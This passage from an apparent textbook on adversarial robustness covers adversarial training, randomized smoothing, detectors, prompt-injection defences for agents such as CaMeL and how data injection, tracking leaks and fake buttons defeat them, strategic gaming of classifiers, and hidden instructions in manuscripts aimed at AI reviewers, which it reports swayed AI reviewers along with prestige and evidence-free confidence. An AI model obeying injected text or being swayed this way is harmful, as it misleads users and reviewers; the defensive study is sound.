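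The linear classifier with 1,000 inputs shows what this training changes. The cat picture scored +1.2, and the worst change within the budget lowered the score by 1.57. Suppose training sets the weights of the 500 least informative inputs to zero, and the clean score drops to +0.9. The worst change can now lower it by only 0.78, so the classifier still outputs "cat". But the discarded inputs carried some information, so a few ordinary pictures that were barely classified correctly before will now be misclassified.

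Adversarial training also requires larger neural networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every picture the same label, although ordinary training had worked well on them. A wide network for CIFAR-10 was 95.2% accurate after ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3% but raised accuracy under attack to the 46% mentioned earlier.

The attack also makes training slow. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so training with seven steps per update takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. A one-step attack would reduce this to about twice as long. But networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks with a large budget resisted only those attacks and had no resistance to PGD. Runqi Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep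 Neural Networks*, studies this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, and traces it to shortcuts that look like robustness during training. Lin's remedies include disturbing the weights to break up the shortcuts.

Researchers are still reducing the time adversarial training takes. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports a method that takes about a third less time per pass through the training data than TRADES-AWP, an established form of adversarial training. TRADES-AWP is itself slow, so the new method may still be much slower than ordinary training.

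### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy but not what the same network would achieve with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* compiles that figure from published results for models on the RobustBench leaderboard. Its table includes only models with a published result for an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same architecture.

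| Dataset and budget | Models compared | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, max norm, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, max norm, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

If the ordinary network is 96% accurate, losing 8 points of accuracy triples the error rate, from 4% to 12%. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary results came from papers with different training recipes.

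Whether the loss is worth it depends on how often attacks occur, as in Goodfellow's comparison. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* is 99.5% accurate on clean pictures. If attacks always fool it, RobustBench's leading model makes fewer errors overall once more than 7.3% of inputs are attacks. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. A bank might accept many extra false alarms to prevent one fraud, and would then prefer the robust model at a much lower rate of attack.

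The trade-off also depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studied models that work out where a photograph was taken by finding the best match in a collection. After three passes through the data, plain adversarial training had reduced clean accuracy by 9.5 points on one model and 6.9 on another, while a modified method had reduced it by 2.2 and 1.4 points. When the loss of clean accuracy was limited to 5 points, the modified method reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack, while plain adversarial training never produced a model within the limit. Without the limit, plain training did slightly better under attack, at 56.1% and 58.3%, but lost roughly three times as much clean accuracy. A student who reports only the highest accuracy under attack would therefore recommend the method that a company is less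 likely to use.

### Randomized smoothing

Testing a model after adversarial training shows only that the attacks tried against it failed. **Certified robustness** is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer on a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) provided such proofs for networks large enough to classify ordinary photographs.

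**Randomized smoothing** turns a network into a new classifier that decides by vote. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy, and has the network classify them all. It then gives the network's most frequent answer. Suppose the picture shows a cat and $\sigma$ is 0.5, half the brightness range, so the copies are very grainy.

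The procedure starts with 100 noisy copies and notes the most frequent answer, "cat". It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that answer. If 90,300 do, the observed share is 90.3%, but the true share over all possible noise could be slightly lower. A standard statistical bound gives at least 90%, with a chance of at most 0.1% that this is too high. Call this lower bound $p$. The certified radius is

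$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations. No change with an L2 size below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. If $p$ is 50% or less, the procedure issues no certificate.

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Cohen and colleagues asked which network, among all those that give "cat" at least 90% of the votes on the original picture, would give it the fewest on the altered one. The worst possible network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the change has size $d$, this network's share of "cat" votes is

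$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

At a distance of 0.32 the share is 74%, and at 0.64 it falls to 50%. Any real network must do at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes alone can't justify a larger radius.

More noise allows larger radii but destroys detail, so the classifier makes more mistakes. The table gives the results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right with at least the listed radius.

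| Radius | Noise ($\sigma$) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The network has to learn from noisy pictures to do even this well, because ordinary training never shows it anything similar.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate guarantees that every picture within the radius gets the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. If the smoothed classifier mistakes the cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees the answer "dog". In use, an attacker may already have altered the picture the classifier receives. The radius is then measured from the altered picture, so the guarantee includes the original if the attacker changed it by less than the radius.

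The radius is also small by the standards of other experiments. An L2 change of 0.64 is enough to alter 1,000 pixel values by 5 brightness levels each, or all 150,528 values of a colour photograph by less than half a level each. The usual limit of 8 levels per value allows an L2 change of up to 12.2, about 19 times the certified radius. The proof also doesn't cover cropping the picture or moving it sideways by one pixel.

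Computing a certificate took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on 2019 hardware. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier gave no answer on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, the share of unanswered pictures fell to 1%. An attacker can cause such refusals by bringing the vote close to a tie, even while staying within the radius. This may be a serious problem for a service that sends every refusal to a human reviewer.

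More copies also allow a larger certified radius, but the radius grows slowly. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of 0.75, and a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies about 1.9.

Simpler models may not need noise or votes. For the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, the smallest successful L2 change, about 0.76, is already a certified radius. Exact methods can also certify small neural networks by checking every way the network could respond, but Cohen and colleagues report that none of these methods had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal signals. Faster methods overestimate what an attacker can do, so they sometimes fail to certify a picture that is safe.

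Smoothing can also protect against poisoning. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the idea from noisy pictures to noisy training labels. The certificate guarantees that a particular prediction will stay the same if an attacker flips no more than a certain number of labels.

### Detecting or cleaning attacked inputs

Many defences change or filter the input before it reaches the model, and leave the model itself unchanged. A detector rejects inputs that look attacked, and a cleaning step tries to remove the attacker's change. Both are attractive because a company can add them to a model that someone else trained, without having to do adversarial training.

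A detector works only if attacked inputs differ from ordinary ones in a way the attacker can't avoid. The attacks the designer collected may differ from ordinary inputs, but an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that fools the model and also passes the check. Carlini and Wagner got past ten detectors in a 2017 paper, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated the noise-based detector this way.

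False alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 pictures and 10 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 9 attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary pictures will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The same detector would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary pictures.

Cleaning depends on the attacker's change being separate from the content. Compression or blurring may remove a faint pattern and leave the cat, but the attacker can look for a change that survives. If a generative model redraws the picture, he can include that step in his search, which is how attacks broke PixelDefend. The change and the content may also not be fully separable. If networks classify partly by faint patterns that carry real information, removing those patterns will reduce accuracy somewhat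 on ordinary pictures.

Before anyone found the mathematics behind smoothing, some researchers had already defended models by taking a vote over noisy copies of each input, but they had no argument covering attacks they hadn't tried. A detector or cleaning step can still be useful without such an argument if the attackers don't know about it or have few attempts. Its designer should then measure how many more attempts an attacker needs and how many ordinary inputs the defence rejects or damages.

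### Testing agents that read outside text

Designers of language-model agents that read email or web pages face the same choice. They can try to recognise prompt injection, or they can limit what outside text can make the agent do. The first approach relies on detection, and attacks adapted to the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested usually got past them.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test bed for both approaches. It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and each environment has its own attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

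The agent changes the simulated inboxes and accounts, so a program can inspect them afterwards to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted, without a language model judging the result. Debenedetti and colleagues report the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate (the share of security cases in which the attacker reaches their goal).

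GPT-4o, then the main model in their experiments, completed 69% of tasks without an attack and 50% under attack, and attacks on it succeeded 48% of the time. Attacks on Command R+, a weaker model, succeeded only 1% of the time, but that model completed just 25% of the user tasks and often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions either. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the task completion rates with and without an attack.

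The researchers also tested a detector, which reduced the attack success rate to 8% but interrupted many legitimate tasks with false alarms. In a simpler defence, the agent chose the tools it would need before reading any outside text and lost access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails could then read them but not send any. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. It can't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases, or when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

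### How CaMeL separates plans from data

In 2025, a team that again included Edoardo Debenedetti took this separation further with a design called CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The first model, the planner, sees the request but never the file. It writes a short program that opens the file, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment. The second model reads the file and returns those two values, but can't call any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and records where every value came from. Before a sensitive step such as a payment, it checks the values against a policy, which might allow payments only to accounts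 the user has paid before.

If someone has hidden an instruction in the file to forward the user's emails, the agent won't follow it, because forwarding emails isn't in the plan and the second model can't add it. Foerster and colleagues call this **control flow integrity**, meaning that only the planner determines which actions can occur, in what order and under which conditions. But the hidden text might make the second model return the attacker's account number, which the agent would then use in the planned steps. Preventing that requires **data flow security**, which in CaMeL depends on the policies.

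This design doesn't rely on recognising malicious text, so clever wording gives a malicious instruction no advantage. However, the planner must choose actions without seeing the data they will process. It can't safely handle a request such as "do everything on the list my colleague sent", because the list determines which actions are needed. It also needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the extended system was reasonably useful only after the researchers added such a description to every tool.

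### What CaMeL costs and where it fails

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo alongside two other systems, Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges, and its own design.

| System | Attacks that succeeded (of 629) | Tasks completed without attack (of 97) | Tasks completed under attack (of 629) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 | 195 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 | 337 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 | 356 |

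CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many ordinary tasks as the other two. The inventors of a rival system ran this comparison. They had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, and missing descriptions of tool outputs could have lowered its score. Even so, a second group, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), report a similar drop in *The LLMbda Calculus*, where switching on the policy checks halves CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks.

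Separation also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured the tokens, or pieces of text, that GPT-4o processed on AgentDojo. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. A step that cleans tool outputs before the agent reads them needed about half as many input tokens as the undefended agent and seemed at least as secure. But like other cleaning steps, it may fail against an attack adapted to it.

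*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) later tested the part of CaMeL that depends on policies. The attacker supplies false data instead of instructions, and the agent carries out its intended task with the wrong values. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 25.0% against CaMeL without policies, and still 23.1% against CaMeL with ordinary policies. A strict version, which also tracks how data influences the program's choices, reduced the rate to zero. The researchers warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real settings than for a test bed.

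The tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues point out that a value can reveal a secret by staying the same. If a program changes a note only when the user's balance is low, an unchanged note reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL, however, marks the note as secret only when it changes. They found another leak in the code around the interpreter. Each attempt reveals one yes-or-no fact, depending on whether a policy blocks it, and the system can retry, so a series of attempts could reveal a whole secret.

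Their defence was a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that secret or untrusted values can't influence others except where the program explicitly allows it. An agent written in it was about as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. The proof doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because someone still has to decide which influences to allow.

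Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's plans averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. For computer tasks, Foerster and colleagues had the planner prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and unexpected pages, and the average plan grew to about 41 calls and 40 branches. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add actions, but could use a fake button to steer the agent into a branch the planner had written for another situation. Policies help little here, because the same click can close a banner or open a malicious site.

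Overcautious trust rules can also break legitimate work without any error message, according to *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026), which compares its method with FIDES, a relative of CaMeL that plans one step at a time. AgentDojo may not reveal how often this happens in practice, since its tasks are fairly short. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses AgentDyn, a newer test bed with longer tasks that include some helpful third-party instructions the agent should follow.

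### Choosing a defence

| What the attacker can do | Suitable defence | Claim it permits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the model and can change every pixel slightly | Adversarial training | This accuracy against the strongest attacks tried within the budget | Clean accuracy, training time |
| Can make any change of small L2 size | Randomized smoothing | No change below this radius alters this answer, with a stated chance of error | Accuracy, thousands of runs per certificate |
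| Can flip some training labels | Smoothing over labels | Flipping up to this many labels doesn't alter this prediction | Accuracy, extra computation |
| Has few attempts and doesn't know the defence | Detector or cleaning step | Attacks of this kind need this many more attempts | False alarms, damaged inputs |
| Can write text that an agent reads | Separate planner, with policies | Outside text can't cause the actions that the policy forbids, if the tracking is correct | Unfinished tasks, extra tokens |

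None of these defences would stop the pirate who streams a boxing match, because no norm limits his changes to the video. They also don't address gaming, where the remedy may be to change the scoring rule.

Designers can combine defences, but the weakest assumption among them limits what they can claim for the whole. If a detector sits in front of a smoothed classifier, the classifier's certificate still covers its answer but not the detector's decision to reject a picture, so an attacker could target the detector to get a legitimate picture rejected.

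### When a broken defence is still a contribution

A student can't know whether her defence will last, but she can design the work so that part of it holds up if the defence doesn't. A proof remains true even when someone improves on it. Two groups had proved guarantees for smoothing before Cohen and colleagues proved one with larger radii. The later result replaced the earlier formulas but didn't make them wrong, and one of the two earlier groups had trained the first certified classifier for ImageNet.

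An explanation can also remain useful after the method built on it is replaced. If a faster form of adversarial training replaces Lin's, the explanation of why one-step training collapses will still help anyone who designs the next method. *No Time to Spare* (Xu, 2026), a doctoral thesis on evasion and backdoors, presents its defences with an analysis of why compressing redundant information in the input makes a model more robust. Another chapter examines existing backdoor attacks, finds that the neurons responsible for them are easy to detect, and constructs an attack without that weakness. Someone may well defeat the thesis's detection methods, perhaps by starting from that chapter, but the finding about the older attacks would still hold.

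A defence that only raises a score gives later researchers much less to build on once it is broken. If the student adds three components and accuracy under AutoAttack rises by two points, a later attack that removes the gain also removes the paper's main result. She can guard against this by testing each component separately, as the thermometer experiments showed, and by stating beforehand which assumption has to hold. CaMeL keeps the planner, the reader and the policies separate, so when Garby and colleagues found leaks in the tracking, other researchers could repair the tracking without giving up that separation.

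## Studying people who game a model's decisions

A lender's rule gives borrowers a reason to change what it measures. They might, for example, spread the same debt over three cards before applying for a loan. Defences against small changes to an input wouldn't help the lender, because they assume a limit on how much the input can change (a perturbation budget), and that assumption can't limit how people arrange their debts.

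### How gaming differs from an attack

Research on gaming models' decisions mostly studies ordinary applicants, authors and sellers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, some parents would soon buy books they didn't intend to read, just to get their children in.

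A person who games a rule may change their real behaviour for months, whereas an attacker usually alters an input just before the model processes it. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. The interests of the person and the decision-maker also overlap. A good student and a good college both benefit when the college admits her, while a spammer gains only when the filter fails. Hardt and colleagues therefore think that earlier models, in which one side's gain was always the other's loss, fit this problem badly.

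Gaming isn't always easy to distinguish from fraud. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a man had studied an African phone lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, worked out its rule, and taken $30,000 in one day. A researcher studying a rule that rewards owning books faces much the same statistical problem whether people buy books, lie about owning them or bribe the person who counts them. The remedies differ, because an institution can punish fraud but has no grounds to punish someone for buying books.

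### Strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a game with two moves. The institution first publishes a rule $f$, where $f(x) = 1$ means that it accepts an applicant with features $x$, and $f(x) = 0$ means that it rejects him. The applicant then changes his features from $x$ to $x'$ at a cost of $c(x, x')$, or leaves them alone. If acceptance is worth $v$ to him, he picks

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \left[ v f(x') - c(x, x') \right]$$

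The institution wants its decision about the altered features to match the correct decision about the original ones. Researchers call the problem **strategic classification**.

Suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose true score is at least 60. Admission is worth 20 to each applicant, and each faked point reduces that benefit by 2, so applicants gain from faking their way in if they need fewer than 10 extra points. If the college sets the threshold at 60, everyone with a true score above 50 can pass. If it expects the faking and sets the threshold at 70, everyone with a true score above 60 can pass, which is almost exactly the group it wanted to admit.

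This solution is simple because faking always costs the same. Hardt and colleagues found that a larger class of costs, which they call separable, is nearly as easy to handle. A separable cost is the price of the features the applicant ends up with minus the value of those he started with, or zero if that is negative. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Everyone who games the rule then aims for the cheapest features it accepts, so any rule, however complicated, accepts everyone whose original features are worth more than a certain amount. The institution only has to choose that amount. Hardt and colleagues give a fast algorithm that chooses it from labelled examples and gets as close to the best possible accuracy as the institution likes.

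With other costs, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory, it is also hard to find a local optimum, a rule that small adjustments can't improve. These are worst-case results, so a student may still find good rules for a particular application.

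Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They roughly estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute of a review. Removing a link to malware, for example, would defeat the purpose of posting the review. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when there was little gaming and the estimates were somewhat wrong. But the researchers calculated how spammers would respond to each classifier instead of observing real responses.

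### What a higher threshold costs honest applicants

The college makes its decisions more accurate by raising the threshold to 70, which forces some qualified applicants to cheat. An honest applicant with a true score of 62 would have passed the original threshold without faking any points, but now she has to fake 8, at a cost of 16, or be rejected.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this effect. They define the **social burden** of a rule as the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted:

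$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' : f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\middle|\; y = 1\right]$$

Here $y = 1$ means the person is qualified. The table shows the burden for 100 applicants whose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so 40 of them are qualified.

| Threshold | True score needed to pass | Unqualified applicants admitted | Average cost per qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 50 | 10 | 0 |
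| 65 | Above 55 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 70 | Above 60 | 0 | 2.50 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general if looking more qualified always takes more effort and looking less qualified takes none. Then any rule has the same effect as a threshold on the probability that an applicant is qualified. An institution that wants more accuracy than it gets by ignoring gaming must raise that threshold, which also raises the burden. Earlier work had concentrated on the two ends of the range, which are 60 and 70 in this example. A college that also cares about its applicants might choose a value in between.

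The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose that faking a point costs some applicants 4 instead of 2, perhaps because they can't afford a coach. They can then fake fewer than 5 points. With the threshold at 70, the college rejects those with true scores between 60 and 65, although they are qualified. With the threshold at 60, it would have admitted them all without any faking. Milli and colleagues prove for two definitions of disadvantage that the gap between groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate, and they illustrate this with FICO credit score data. They also note that real people are unlikely to respond optimally. An honest applicant who doesn't know how to fake 8 points will fail even though the model predicts that she will pass.

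The proof takes the cost of faking as given, but an institution may be able to raise it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) considers doing this through the risk of an audit. Suppose the college keeps its threshold at 60 and checks the true scores of a random tenth of those who pass. If it only expels the cheats it catches, faking is still worth 18 on average, and everyone with a true score between 51 and 60 will do it. If it also fines them 180, the expected gain before the cost of faking is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 180, or zero, so nobody fakes and the applicant at 62 bears no cost. This requires a check that reveals the true score and a fine of nine times the value of admission, which few institutions could impose.

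### Gaming and real improvement

So far, the applicant who scored 62 could only fake the extra points. If she could spend the same effort on learning, a demanding rule might lead her to learn more. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies how to design rules that lead people to improve.

In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several actions. The institution can't see the actions, only features such as marks, which the effort raises:

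$$F_i = f_i\left(\sum_j \alpha_{ji} x_j\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the effort spent on action $j$, $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much that action contributes to feature $i$, and $f_i$ is a rising curve that may flatten as effort grows.

One of their examples is a course graded on a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, cheat on the test, or look up homework answers online. Suppose an hour of study adds 1 point to each mark, while an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 1.5 points to only one. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating on it adds 1.2 points to the grade, while an hour of study adds 1. If the teacher weights the test and homework equally, an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds only 0.75, so studying is the best choice even if the teacher never catches anyone.

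Changing the weights doesn't always help. If an hour of dishonesty added 3 points, a student could spend half an hour on each kind and gain 1.5 points on each mark, more than an hour of study would add. Any grading rule that rewards higher marks would then reward dishonesty more than study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum of the marks can produce the intended effort unless this kind of substitution is possible. If it is, the teacher has to change the assessment, for example by supervising the test.

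They apply the same reasoning to a restaurant on a review site. The owner can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both reviews and visitor numbers. Ranking restaurants by a balance of the two therefore gives the owner more reason to improve the food.

A rule can also encourage behaviour that is neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks, who studied a tool that estimates the risk to children in a family. The estimate depends partly on whether the family has used public services such as food stamps, so parents might avoid help they need in order to look less risky.

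To choose the weights, the teacher has to know how much each action raises each mark, and the students have to know the rule and respond sensibly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumption about students. In its model, people may misunderstand the rule or how one feature affects another, and they aim for a reasonably high chance of passing rather than the highest possible score.

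### Phone data in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a rule, designed to withstand gaming, on people who had money to gain from gaming it. They know of no earlier study that did this.

Björkegren and colleagues first simulated the usual approach, which is to keep the rule secret and retrain it when it stops working. Lowd and Meek had found that frequent retraining was the only defence that worked for spam filters. In the simulation, the most informative behaviour was also the easiest to change, and half the people could change their behaviour ten times as easily as the others. A standard rule had a mean squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but retraining again produced a rule close to the original, and the process kept alternating between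 the two. A rule designed to account for people's responses in advance had an error of about 7 throughout. The simulation shows that retraining can fail badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to make the harm large.

The field experiment imitated phone-based lending. About 27% of Kenyan adults then had an outstanding loan from a digital lender, and such lenders commonly score applicants by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to characteristics predicted from phone use. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts. The experiment had four steps:

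1. In some weeks, participants received no reward for changing their behaviour. Together with a survey, these weeks showed how phone use was related to income and other characteristics.
2. In other weeks, the researchers paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to find out how easily people could change it.
3. They trained a standard rule and one that took these costs into account.
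4. They offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. They chose the rule at random, and also whether to tell the participant the formula.

Let $\beta$ be the weights that the rule gives to each behaviour, $C$ the costs of changing them, and $x$ a person's natural behaviour. If the costs rise with the square of the change, the person will move to $x + C^{-1}\beta$. The robust rule minimises the prediction error at that point instead of at $x$:

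$$\min_{\alpha, \beta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - \alpha - \beta^\top (x + C^{-1}\beta)\right)^2\right]$$

If everyone changed their behaviour equally, adjusting the constant $\alpha$ could offset the shift, much as the college offset 10 faked points by raising its threshold. But some people can game a model more easily than others. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, estimated that gaming was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

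The same version gives the two rules for income. The weights are in US cents per action, and the cost is in cents per action squared.

| Behaviour in a week | Cost of changing it | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The expected change in a behavior is its weight divided by its cost. Under the standard rule, people should send about 11 fewer texts a week and make one more call. Under the robust rule, the weight on texts sent should reduce them by only about 3. Participants who knew the standard formula sent 16 fewer texts and made 12 more calls, but the standard errors were 15 and 9, so neither change was clearly different from zero. Participants told only to act like a high earner tended to send more texts and make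 fewer calls, the opposite of what the rule rewarded.

Publishing the formula increased the standard rule's prediction error by 23% (standard error 5.9 points). With the robust rule, the increase was 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The robust rule therefore removed 59% of the increase in error caused by publishing the formula, but the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 96%. In the 2020 version, the typical error was $4.00 for the secret standard rule, $4.93 for the published standard rule and $4.31 for the published robust rule.

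Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) describe in an online appendix several ways the design protected the comparison. Participants had to opt in each week before seeing their task, so the task couldn't influence who opted in. Nobody received a secret version after seeing a published one for the same characteristic. But the analysis left out people who failed to upload their data, and a disappointing task might have made people less likely to upload.

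The results also combine three characteristics: income, intelligence and how actively people used their phones. In the 2020 version, a rule with three behaviours explained only about 2% of the differences in income and less than 1% of those in intelligence. Paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate. The experiment is good evidence that people's responses can spoil a published rule and that allowing for them helps, but it isn't evidence that phone data can identify poor people reliably. Participants also had only a week to respond to each task, whereas borrowers could learn from one another for years.

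A student probably couldn't afford to measure costs with an experiment, but a survey may be enough. The appendix gives the error that the researchers' model predicts for three income rules once people know the formula: $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on survey answers, and $3.59 for a robust rule based on the experiment. For intelligence, the three rules were almost identical. These are predictions, so someone would still have to test the survey-based rule on real people.

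### Eligibility scores in Colombia

The person who records the data can also change it. Colombia used household interviews to calculate a poverty score that determined who could receive health insurance and other social benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied how these scores changed over time.

Poverty should vary smoothly across a large population, so about as many households should score just below the eligibility threshold as just above it. Suppose we would expect 1,000 households in each group, but the records show 1,400 just on the eligible side and 600 just on the ineligible side. The most likely explanation is that someone manipulated the scores of about 400 households to make them eligible, although the counts can't identify who cheated.

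Camacho and Conover found that such a jump appeared suddenly, exactly at the threshold, when local officials received the formula for the score. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. Camacho and Conover (2010) report in a working paper that the number of interviews had risen around local elections even before officials had the formula. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation after the formula's release corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

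The timing and position of the jump make an innocent explanation unlikely, and the link with elections suggests that politicians were involved. But households can also cheat, and Björkegren and colleagues quote anecdotes of people hiding their possessions or borrowing children. Counting households near the threshold would miss anyone whose false score was far below it. In the web appendix to *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover use the numbers of community organisations and newspapers in each municipality to estimate how hard it was to cheat there. These numbers don't vary over time, so they can't show whether cheating fell when public oversight improved.

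Smaller changes to a questionnaire can affect people's answers too. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. Students can start with existing records of this kind, such as Camacho and Conover's public replication data.

### Manuscripts that instruct AI reviewers

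In mid-2025, readers discovered that some researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. Some of the affected preprints were due to be withdrawn. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies found such instructions could raise an AI reviewer's scores and change the ranking of submissions.

This is prompt injection by authors who hoped for a better review. Whether it works depends partly on the conference's rules. ICML 2025 banned reviewers from using language models because submissions are confidential, so hidden instructions could affect only reviewers who broke the ban. Some conferences may have quite a few such reviewers. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had written or modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several AI conferences. By contrast with ICML,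 AAAI 2026, which had over 23,000 valid submissions, added one AI review to two human ones in the first round.

If the organisers run the AI reviewer, they can remove hidden text before the model reads the paper. Separating plans from data, as CaMeL does, would stop a manuscript from making the reviewer do anything except write a review. But the review has to depend on the manuscript, so separation can't stop an author from influencing the verdict.

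Authors can also influence AI reviewers openly. Wang and colleagues gave two AI reviewers a varied sample of ICLR 2025 submissions, with and without a particular change, and compared the scores. The AI reviewers favoured papers from prestigious institutions, penalised cautious writing and were swayed by confident replies that contained no evidence. Manipulated background material also affected their reviews.

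An author who deletes his caveats may not be breaking any rule, and he needs no technical skill to do it. The AI reviewer then gives him a higher score for a less informative paper, much as a badly weighted grade rewards a student for cheating. Comparing scores with and without the caveats shows how the change affects an AI reviewer, but not how many authors will make it or whether human reviewers would be less impressed by it.

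### A constant answer that wins benchmarks

Language model developers have a similar incentive, because a high rank on a public benchmark attracts attention. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, a language model compares a new model's answers with an older model's, and in MT-Bench it scores answers out of 10.

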